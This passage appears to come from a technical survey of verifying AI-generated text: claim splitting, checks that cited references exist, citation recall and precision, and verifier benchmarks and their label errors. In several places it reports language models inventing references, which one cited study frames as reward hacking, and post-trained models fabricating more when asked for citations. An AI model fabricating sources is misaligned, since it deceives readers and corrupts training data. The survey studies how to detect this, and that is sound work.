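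Akhter and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-14B, judge whether each whole rumor was true or false. In some tests, it received the rumor and all the evidence, without sub-claims. In others, it received the rumor and its sub-claims, each followed by either all the evidence or only the sentences that annotators had matched to that sub-claim. The researchers also varied whether the sub-claims came with verdicts. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the two possible answers.

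| Sub-claims shown | Full evidence | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | – |
| With correct verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Without verdicts | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| With Qwen's own verdicts | 0.434 | 0.596 |

Splitting raised the score by 0.063 when the model received matched evidence and correct verdicts. No working system has correct verdicts in advance, because the verifier has to produce them. Without verdicts, matched evidence left the score slightly below the unsplit baseline. Qwen's own verdicts gave 0.596 with matched evidence, but these runs used a smaller test set and varied more, so the apparent gain over 0.564 is uncertain. When the full evidence was repeated instead, the same imperfect verdicts lowered the score substantially.

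Two other collections had neither matched evidence nor verdicts for the sub-claims. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, adding sub-claims lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be due to chance.

The experiment tested overall verdicts on rumors, but a developer checking a training document needs to find individual errors, such as a wrong number. One of the rumors, about the 2015 Germanwings crash, gave the number of people on board as 148. News reports gave it as 150, so the annotators marked that sub-claim false. The rumor as a whole still counted as true, and the prompt for the unsplit test told the model not to require perfection. The results are a good reason not to combine sub-claims into an overall verdict without well-matched evidence, but they don't show that a model reading the whole rumor would have noticed the wrong number.

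Matching evidence is also easier when the developer has stored the source passages behind each document.

### Judging whole sentences or passages

The simplest alternative is to give the verifier each sentence intact. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized checkers. Splitting also required two to four times as many checks, because a typical statement contained two to four atomic claims. The paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

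Results on numerical claims are similar for models that reason at length. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting claims improved the F1 of trained classifiers by 31.6%, though splitting too finely or too little caused errors. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a language model produced several lines of reasoning about each claim. Splitting the claim into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model toward side issues. The lines of reasoning already covered several aspects of the claim, so splitting it added little.

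If a developer does split a document, very small pieces seem to be a mistake. Magomere and colleagues compared splitting methods across six test settings, where a sentence passed only if all its sub-claims did. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and an F1 of 65.5 out of 100, while VeriScore's prompt produced 8.3 claims and an F1 of 69.8. Their own splitter, a trained version of that model, produced 8.1 claims and an F1 of 71.8. DyDecomp, which left most text almost whole at 1.7 claims, scored 65.9, but it used different models, so its result is weaker evidence about the effect of claim size.

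The better reason to grade claims instead of sentences is that judges agree on them more often. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two models can share a mistake. But a judge grading a sentence with one wrong detail must either pass the error or fail the correct parts.

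Checking claims individually also lets a developer keep more correct text. When Bouchard and colleagues graded GPT-4o's biographies, 79% of the claims were correct but only 53% of the sentences were. The gap is somewhat inflated because they removed subjective claims but kept all sentences. Even so, a developer who deletes every sentence that fails will lose many correct facts along with the wrong ones.

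It is sensible to use claims to locate errors, but also to give the verifier the original sentence and its neighbors. The verifier can then detect when the splitter has dropped a qualifier, such as "in dry weather". *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, leaves sentences whole and gives the model the full abstract and introduction when it picks out the main findings. Current models can read long passages easily, so the extra context does much less harm than wrongly deleting a fact.

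### Faults that span several claims

Suppose chapter 2 of a textbook dates a bridge to 1932 and chapter 9 dates it to 1934, each following a different source. A verifier that compares each claim only with the source it came from will pass both. Software has to compare the claims with each other to find the conflict.

*BioDivergence* (2026) stores each claim from a biomedical abstract with its article, its position in the text and the things it mentions, so that a later program can pair claims from different abstracts that may conflict. The same record would work within one document. The two reports that the *DEER* evaluators split had an average of 364 claims. A report with that many claims has 66,066 possible pairs, so the program should compare only claims about the same subject.

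A claim-by-claim check also misses slant, because context that the document omits can't be extracted as a claim. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit nuanced writing that deceives by implication.

An argument can also fail when the facts it cites are true. Suppose the article reports that the bridge's tolls fell in 1950 and that traffic rose in 1951, then concludes that the cut paid for itself. The records may support both facts, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the revenue figures. A splitter can extract the conclusion as a claim, but the verifier will search for a passage that states it. If it finds none, it will label the claim unsupported, as it would any fact the records omit. To find the flaw, a model or a person has to read the whole argument and check whether the premises justify the conclusion.

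## Checking that citations exist and support the text

When a generator writes that the Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932 and cites a county history, a verifier has to check that the history exists and that it supports the date. Software can usually check whether a source exists by searching bibliographic databases, but a model has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim.

### From a reference to a verdict

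The software first splits the reference into its title, authors, venue, year and any identifier. The most common identifier is a DOI, a permanent code that a central service links to the publisher's record. The software looks up the identifier and compares the record with the reference, since a working DOI may belong to a different work. If the reference has no identifier, or the lookup finds no record, the software searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

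Records rarely match a reference letter for letter, so the software needs a rule for how close is close enough. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a weighted score:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years (half credit if they differ by one), and v the similarity of the venues. Each runs from 0 to 1. A reference that scores at least 0.85 counts as existing, one that scores below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything in between is unresolved.

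A reference with the right title, year and venue but invented authors scores 0.80, so it is labelled unresolved. If the surnames overlap by half, it scores 0.90 and passes. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and found that 31 of the 32 references labelled as existing were real. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and they could not settle the other 15. A developer who accepted the unresolved references would train on many invented ones.

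Web addresses need a different test, because real pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried links from ten models and research agents, then looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead. The researchers counted dead links with no archived copy as hallucinated, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links. The archive misses some pages, so a few of those links may once have worked.

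The link check did not count a link as dead if the site blocked automated access, as academic publishers often do. A test with a real browser found that 99.7% of these pages were live, though a simpler script would have rejected them all.

The generator can also run this check while it writes. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

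Once the software has located a work, it fetches the text and finds the passages closest to the citing sentence. A judge model then decides whether those passages support the sentence.

### How often reference checkers are wrong

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a test for the first half of this chain, with 2,526 reference-list entries. Of these, 1,036 are correct, mostly for papers from machine-learning conferences, and the rest each have one of 14 types of error. A single look-up exposes a DOI that leads nowhere, but it takes more work to notice that a real title is listed with another paper's authors, or that someone has cited "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attention Is All You Want".

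Twelve models judged the entries from memory, with false-alarm rates from 5% to 70%. The table shows five of these models, followed by two setups that include database look-ups. The last column applies the precision formula from the first section to a reference list with a 2% base rate, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers.

| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flag precision at a 2% base rate |
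|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| Two-stage cascade with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% |

Without tools, about one in six to one in ten flags from the better verifiers are correct, compared with one in 39 from DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the five because it flags few references, but it misses more than half of the bad ones. That may suit a conference, where a person must examine every flag and a false one means wrongly accusing an author. A developer who can simply drop flagged references might prefer one of the Claude models and accept losing about 15% of the good references.

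These rates are not stable. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, its false-alarm rate was 7.2%, but in September it was 15.4% under the same model name. A developer should measure the verifier again before each large run.

The age of the cited works also matters. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A model working from memory tends to mistake unfamiliar papers for fake ones.

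Dedicated software has similar trouble. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on a small sample of 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, flagging 20 sound references (28%), but it missed 15 bad ones.

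### When a look-up finds nothing

Database look-ups can make up for gaps in a model's memory and raise the catch rate, but they can also cause more false alarms. When Kim and colleagues allowed models up to five look-ups per entry, catch rates reached 97% to 99% and false-alarm rates were 43% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate was about 3.4 times its rate without tools. The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, even though every database lacks some real papers.

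To isolate this effect, the researchers searched three databases for every entry and applied different rules to the same results. Flagging an entry when any database lacked it caught 84% of the bad entries but also wrongly flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging an entry only when all three lacked it reduced false alarms to 5%, but it caught only 25% of the bad entries because a title search doesn't reveal when a real paper is cited under the wrong authors or venue. A verifier therefore has to check for contradictions in the records it finds as well as for missing records.

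Some look-ups fail before any search runs. Semantic Scholar rejected the API key that Kim and colleagues used, and OpenAlex began requiring a key in early 2026. If a program treats an error message as an empty result, it will flag real works as missing whenever a service is down or limits traffic.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a judge model that searched the web. The search deteriorated during data collection, so the judge failed to confirm real works and its verdicts shifted toward "fabricated". Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

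Software should record "not found" and "not checked" as separate outcomes and retry any reference marked "not checked". A completed search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated, so the reference needs further checking. In an audit of computing-education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found no title match for 239 of 904 references. The researchers then searched by hand, and called a reference hallucinated only if they could find no valid record and could show that some detail was false.

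The two-stage cascade in the table applies these lessons. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater compares each entry with database records and labels it verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain entries go to a language model with look-up tools. In the main test set, the program settled 882 of 1,119 entries. It forwarded the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which decided 153, and the researchers counted the remaining 84 as flagged. Because the model checked only a fifth of the entries, it had fewer chances to wrongly flag valid ones.

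Kim and colleagues call the cascade's results an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The tool's checks partly mirror the error types in the test, so it may do worse on unanticipated errors. On a second set of entries, the cascade's false-alarm rate was higher, at 5.8%.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a bad reference. In four of the 14 types, the reference cites a real work but gets details wrong, such as the conference. If a user counts flags on these as false alarms, bibtex-updater alone beats the cascade. In training data, a wrong conference is still a false statement, but software can correct it from the record.

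### How a 17% rate became 0.14%

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an audit whose own errors had made real citations look fabricated. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were untraceable. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the work and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

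The original program read references from the text of PDF files, where the spaces between words often disappear. If the space after a DOI was missing, the program read the next words as part of the DOI. When the lookup failed, it recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the identifier, and another 33 contained only part of one. The program also appears to have mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

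İlter traced the 939 supposedly untraceable citations back to the papers' source files. The new software confirmed 652 of them as real works, and 208 matched nothing in any reference list. None was a fabrication. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

The new audit took the reference lists directly from the source files and never treated a reference as nonexistent just because a look-up failed. Software verified 8,645 references. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful ones with the help of an AI assistant.

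Nine of the 13 fabrications were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine real and invented details to describe a publication that does not exist. One cites the 2023 Self-Refine paper, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Another cites CodeMixBench, but with two co-authors and a conference added and the title changed. Both have the correct arXiv identifier, so a program that only resolves identifiers would find a real paper and accept the reference.

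Title searches did little better. The first automated pass put only five of the 13 in the categories meant for likely fabrications and classed the other eight as partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter then used software to compare authors, which flagged 67 references whose titles resembled those of real works but whose author names were wrong. Only four of these were fabricated. Most cited real works, including one that credited a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently after its illustrator, Paweł Jońca. İlter suspects that error came from automatically harvested records.

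The 0.14% figure could be somewhat low because the first pass accepted any reference whose title closely matched a record. İlter compared authors only for the doubtful references, so a real title with invented authors would have passed. Even so, the fabrication rate in these papers is probably far below the 2% that Kim and colleagues assumed. At 0.14%, fewer than one in 100 flags from a verifier with Claude Opus 4.7's rates would be correct, compared with about one in 27 from the cascade.

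References that a generator writes from memory are much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues asked four models for references without giving them a search tool. Their pipeline confirmed at most 47.5% of the references for any combination of model and prompt, and almost none for some combinations.

Asking a model for citations can make it fabricate more. Naboulsi compared open models before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the same models before post-training.

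A developer who asks a generator for references should also supply the sources. If the generator works from stored passages, it can cite a passage's identifier, and software can copy the reference from the stored record. The generator then cannot invent an author or alter a title in the reference.

Seeds can also contain fabricated references, which the generator may repeat. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit of biomedical papers that found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from early 2026.

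### Citation recall and citation precision

A correct reference may still be attached to the wrong sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support a text:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that help support their statement / all citations

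A statement without a citation lowers recall. A generator could achieve high recall by citing hundreds of pages for every sentence, but its precision would be low because most of those pages would add nothing. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision if the statement's citations together fully support it and no single one does.

Suppose a document makes three statements about the Aldmere Bridge. The first cites one source for the opening year and another for the truck limit, and together they support it. The second cites one source that supports it and one about a different bridge. The third has no citation. Recall is 2/3 because citations support two of the three statements, and precision is 3/4 because three of the four citations help support their statements.

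Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four search engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The engines with less accurate citations gave answers that people found more useful, although four systems are too few to establish a pattern. One possible reason is that some engines copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but brought in irrelevant text.

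Gao, Yen and colleagues automated both measures in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), using a model that predicts whether one text implies another. Their program marks a citation as irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself but the other citations together do.

That rule can fail when sources overlap. Suppose two sources give the bridge's opening year and a third gives the truck limit. Removing either of the first two changes nothing, so the program labels both irrelevant. If a developer deleted both, the opening year would have no source. Deleting one citation at a time and retesting the statement after each deletion is safer.

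### Working links to pages that do not support the text

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For each sentence with a citation, it checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic and whether the page supported the stated facts. Judge models made the last two checks. The table shows six of the 14 models.

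| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the cited statements. A developer who checked only links and topics would let most of the unsupported statements into the corpus.

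Letting models search more made their citations less likely to support the text. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's support rate fell from 80% to 58%, with nearly all of the drop within the first 50 calls. GPT-5.4's fell from 79% to 46% by 10 calls, then more slowly to 17%. Links generally still worked and the cited pages were generally still on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

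The scoring method may account for part of both results. The topic judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't state a limit for the judge that assessed support. If that judge had the same limit, it would have missed facts further down the page. It gave a zero to absent, uncertain and contradicted facts alike, so a sound citation could have scored zero because the page was cut short.

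Two other choices could also lower the scores. When several sentences preceded a citation, the program applied the citation to all of them, including sentences it was not meant to cover. The program also scored each citation separately, so two sources that supported a sentence only when combined could both fail, whereas citation recall would have counted the sentence as supported. Longer research may well lead a model to combine more sources in one sentence, which would explain some of the decline.

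The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they do not report how often it was wrong. The true support rates are probably higher than the table shows. Scoring problems probably do not explain the whole gap, because the same method gave both models about 80% when they made only two tool calls.

### How much of the source the judge reads

A verifier can have the right page and still reject a sound citation because the page's text was extracted badly. In *AtomCite* (2026), verifiers that read text extracted from page images wrongly flagged 44% to 49% of sound citations, most often because a table had lost its columns. For example, the verifier rejected a correct claim about the fat content of safflower after reading such a table, but accepted it when given the page image.

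Another common shortcut is to check a citation against only the paper's abstract. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined biomedical citations whose identifiers were real. Two judge models were given only the title and abstract of each cited paper. One rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, and the other rated 10.6% that way. They rated many others as only partly supportive, including 46% of those from the model DeepSeek-V4. Some of the missing details may have been in the body of the papers.

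The judge therefore needs a way to report that it lacked the text. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) include a verdict of "insufficient material" and specify that failing to obtain a source does not count as a contradiction. They also forbid the judge from using other sources to justify a citation. If the cited history does not mention the bridge's opening, the citation is bad even if a newspaper confirms the year.

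A judge can also be too lenient and accept a source just because it covers the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) addresses this in legal writing, where citations usually name a page. Its prompt requires the judge to confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited page and to decide whether that page supports the specific claim, since the relevant passage might be elsewhere in the case.

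Reading every source in full takes a lot of work, so a verifier can do it only for doubtful claims. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing system of the same name that first compares each atomic claim with summaries of the cited sources. If the summaries don't support the claim, the system checks the full text before deciding. Another model then corrects or removes the unsupported claims.

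This raised citation recall from 61% to 74%. Deleting unsupported claims raises recall automatically, so the gain does not measure how many claims the system repaired correctly. Recall reached 95% among claims that had a citation, so most of the remaining shortfall came from uncited claims, for which a verifier has to find evidence itself.

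## How well verifiers judge a claim against a given source

After software pairs a claim with a source, a verifier reads both and returns a verdict. *MiniCheck* defines the task as a function M(D, c), which equals 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it doesn't. If there are several documents, the claim passes when at least one supports it on its own.

A claim that needs two sources together will fail the check unless the developer joins them into one document. The same problem occurs when citations are scored one at a time.

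A verdict of 0 can mean that the document contradicts the claim or only that it doesn't mention it. A contradicted date should be corrected, while an unmentioned one needs more evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia written by a language model, uses three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. Its prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. Without that rule, a judge model tends to mark unmentioned claims as refuted and so overcounts false claims.

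### Kinds of verifier

Some small models are trained only to judge claims against a source. The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters and scores each claim from 0 to 1, counting anything above 0.5 as supported. Running it on a test of 13,000 claims cost about $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Some newer checkers also explain their verdicts. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker partly by rewarding explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict.

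A developer can also prompt a general model with the document, the claim and an instruction. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of all but one of the models tested in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025).

Decision models, which several companies released in 2026, choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability without writing any text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one of them, TypeSafe's Jev, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Checking a thousand claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

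Probabilities from different verifiers may not mean the same thing. Jev produces a probability as part of its answer. With some general models, software can calculate one from the probabilities of the words "supported" and "unsupported", but OpenAI doesn't provide those word probabilities for Astra. A user could ask Astra to state its confidence in words, but stated confidence is a different quantity.

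A verifier's probability may separate supported from unsupported claims fairly well and still be a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. Do Rosario and Atef tried accepting Jev's confident verdicts and sending the rest of the claims to Astra. This matched Astra's accuracy at a third of the cost, but so did sending a similar share of claims chosen at random. The test had only 495 claims, so it could have missed a small benefit from using the probability.

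Finally, a panel puts the same claim to several verifiers and combines their answers.

### How MiniCheck learned to check claims

Real errors are expensive to label, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to create training examples. Its first method starts with a claim and builds documents around it. The claim might be "The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932 and can carry trucks of up to 40 tons."

GPT-3.5 splits this into two atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the opening year, these might be "The bridge opened two years before the Aldmere ferry closed" and "The ferry made its last crossing in 1934." GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all four sentences without stating either fact. This gives a supported example that a verifier can't solve by finding "1932" in the text.

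To create an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the four sentences missing. A separate GPT-4 check confirms that the remaining sentence in the pair and the claim's other fact don't imply the missing fact. The team then pairs the documents with shorter versions of the claim:

| Document | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Opened in 1932 and carries 40 tons | Supported |
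| Ferry's last crossing missing | Opened in 1932 and carries 40 tons | Unsupported |
| Ferry's last crossing missing | Carries 40 tons | Supported |

Because one missing sentence changes the label for one claim and not for another, the model has to check every fact.

The second method starts with human-written documents, which are more like the ones a verifier will be used on. Software cuts each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in a sentence. The software then deletes sentences from a part one at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports each fact in the summary. The method also tests each summary against the other two parts, which sometimes support it less directly.

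The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 from ANLI, an older collection for testing whether one text implies another. The resulting model averaged 74.7% on the benchmark described below, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. AlignScore, an earlier checker, reached 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples.

This training has two weaknesses. GPT-4 assigned many of the labels, so MiniCheck can reproduce its mistakes. The new examples also train the model mainly to detect missing evidence. Generators often contradict the source instead, by replacing a name or number with a similar one, and MiniCheck must learn to detect such contradictions mostly from ANLI.

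### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark for this task. It combines datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The original ten datasets included news summaries, answers with sources and Wikipedia sentences. The maintainers later added RAGTruth, which brought the test set to 29,320 claims.

The score for each dataset is balanced accuracy:

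balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

Balanced accuracy is (c + 1 − f)/2, where c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A verifier that passes everything scores 50%, however few bad claims the dataset contains. The leaderboard gives its 11 datasets equal weight, although RAGTruth has 16,371 claims and the smallest has 358. The averaging method can change the result. Do Rosario and Atef calculated 73.3% for Jev by averaging across datasets and 79.3% by pooling all the claims.

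LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* compares verifiers without adjusting their thresholds for each dataset. Hobbs and Hinson copied its top scores on 9 November 2026 and rechecked them on 15 November. They added their own panel, GauntletScore, which combines three verifiers. The table shows the average score and the scores on four of the datasets.

| Verifier | Average of 11 | ExpertQA | AggreFact-CNN | LFQA | REVEAL |
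|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 60.0% | 76.5% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 60.6% | 65.5% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 60.2% | 63.9% | 87.9% | 91.6% |

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and tested it themselves. They froze the system before the test and released its verdicts, so others can recalculate its score, but they kept the system and the names of its three verifiers secret. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by only 0.06 points. AggreFact-CNN has just 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more would raise the overall average by 0.08 points.

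Progress has been slow on this benchmark. On the ten original datasets, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max now averages about 78.4%. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists, the score rose only from 59.2% to 60.4%.

Verifiers with similar averages can make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson compared their panel with its individual members on a sample of 2,992 claims. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a general frontier model.

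| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

On the full test set, Readers A and B caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of supported ones. Reader C caught more of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected about twice as many supported ones.

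Do Rosario and Atef found a similar contrast. Jev and Astra were within a point of each other in balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%. Raising Astra's reasoning effort barely changed its score.

These rates also vary with the material. Reader A caught 84% of unsupported claims in one dataset but only 37% in AggreFact-CNN, where the claims are multi-sentence news summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 80.2% on sources of fewer than 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more, though the mix of datasets also differed between the two groups. A developer with long sources may not get the average catch rate.

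Papers also differ in which class they call positive, so the same term can describe opposite errors. Hobbs and Hinson treat "supported" as positive, so their true-positive rate is the share of good claims kept. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, report recall for descriptions of invented people and things, so their recall is the share of those descriptions caught.

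*MiniCheck* is inconsistent about what counts as a false positive. Its classifier labels supported claims 1, so a false positive would be an unsupported claim that passes. But in its introduction, *MiniCheck* argues for few false positives "as most generated statements are correct", which makes sense only if a false positive is a supported claim that gets flagged. Before using a published rate, a developer should find out which items are in its denominator.

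### How much of the error belongs to the labels

The benchmark counts a verifier as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label, but some labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models judge every example. Two people reviewed an example when at least one model disagreed with the label and three judge models found its reasoning sound.

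The reviewers looked at 344 disputed examples and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The models were wrong in the other 68, about a fifth. Across the full collection, 6.7% of examples had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous.

Many of the ambiguous examples required context or background knowledge to judge. One claim called a football team the "Red Devils", while the article called it "United". A reader who knows that both names can mean Manchester United may accept the claim, but another reader may not. Other examples were ambiguous because of precision, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

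The corrections affected some datasets far more than others. Among the sampled ExpertQA claims, the number counted as unsupported fell from 50 to 29, and in AggreFact-CNN it fell from 47 to 21. The verifiers therefore probably work better than their low catch rates on these datasets suggest.

The corrections also changed the rankings. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo and colleagues left the four models that had flagged the disputed examples out of the ranking, but the method could still favor models similar to those four. People reviewed a label only if at least one of the four disagreed with it, so a wrong label that all four accepted went uncorrected even if MiniCheck had judged the example correctly.

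If the same error rates applied across LLM-AggreFact, a perfect verifier would score only about 89%, assuming it matched half of the ambiguous labels by luck. Bad labels would then explain roughly half of the gap between the best score and 100%. These estimates are rough at best. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined rate of 16% to the full datasets, because they removed unclear claims and balanced the sample before looking for errors.

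Scores on the cleaned examples are higher. Si and colleagues tested verifiers on about 1,200 of them and reported macro-F1 scores of 86.4 for FaithLens, 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the supported and unsupported classes, so these scores can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard. Part of the increase must also come from removing unclear claims, which made up about 42% of the original examples.

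### Typical mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, trained a small verifier (1 billion parameters) to write out its reasoning and then classified its errors. A stronger model will make fewer errors, possibly in different proportions.

On LLM-AggreFact, the verifier's most common mistake was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. It made this mistake on 5.3% of all examples. For instance, it accepted an unsupported claim about a football manager's complaint because the phrases matched the article. Larger verifiers make similar mistakes. In AggreFact-CNN, Reader A passed some summaries that reversed two sides or gave a wrong time or quantity. GauntletScore caught several of these by reading the summary one sentence at a time.

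Verifiers can also reject a supported claim because its wording differs from the source's. Rao and Callison-Burch gave MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version a document stating that water boils at 212°F and the claim that it boils at 100°C. The model rejected the claim, apparently because "100" was not in the document.

Excessive caution caused 41% of the small verifier's errors on scientific claims. For example, it rejected a sentence about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. GauntletScore was also too cautious on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences, where it wrongly rejected 29% of the supported claims. In a sample of its WiCE errors, most of the panel's own mistakes involved claims that accurately reworded the source or included a minor detail that the source lacked. AI agents reviewed these errors, and no person checked their work.

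A larger model can be more cautious than a smaller one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave two models from the same family 300 claims with fixed evidence. The 27-billion-parameter model answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so for 93. The larger model was right slightly more often when it decided, but it gave fewer correct answers overall, 156 against 186.

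The third common mistake is failing to combine evidence from several sentences. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview about airline delays. One speaker reports that airlines blame the weather and labor problems, and another accepts the weather excuse but not the labor one. A summary stating that experts disagree with both excuses is wrong, but a verifier has to combine the two speakers' statements to detect the error.

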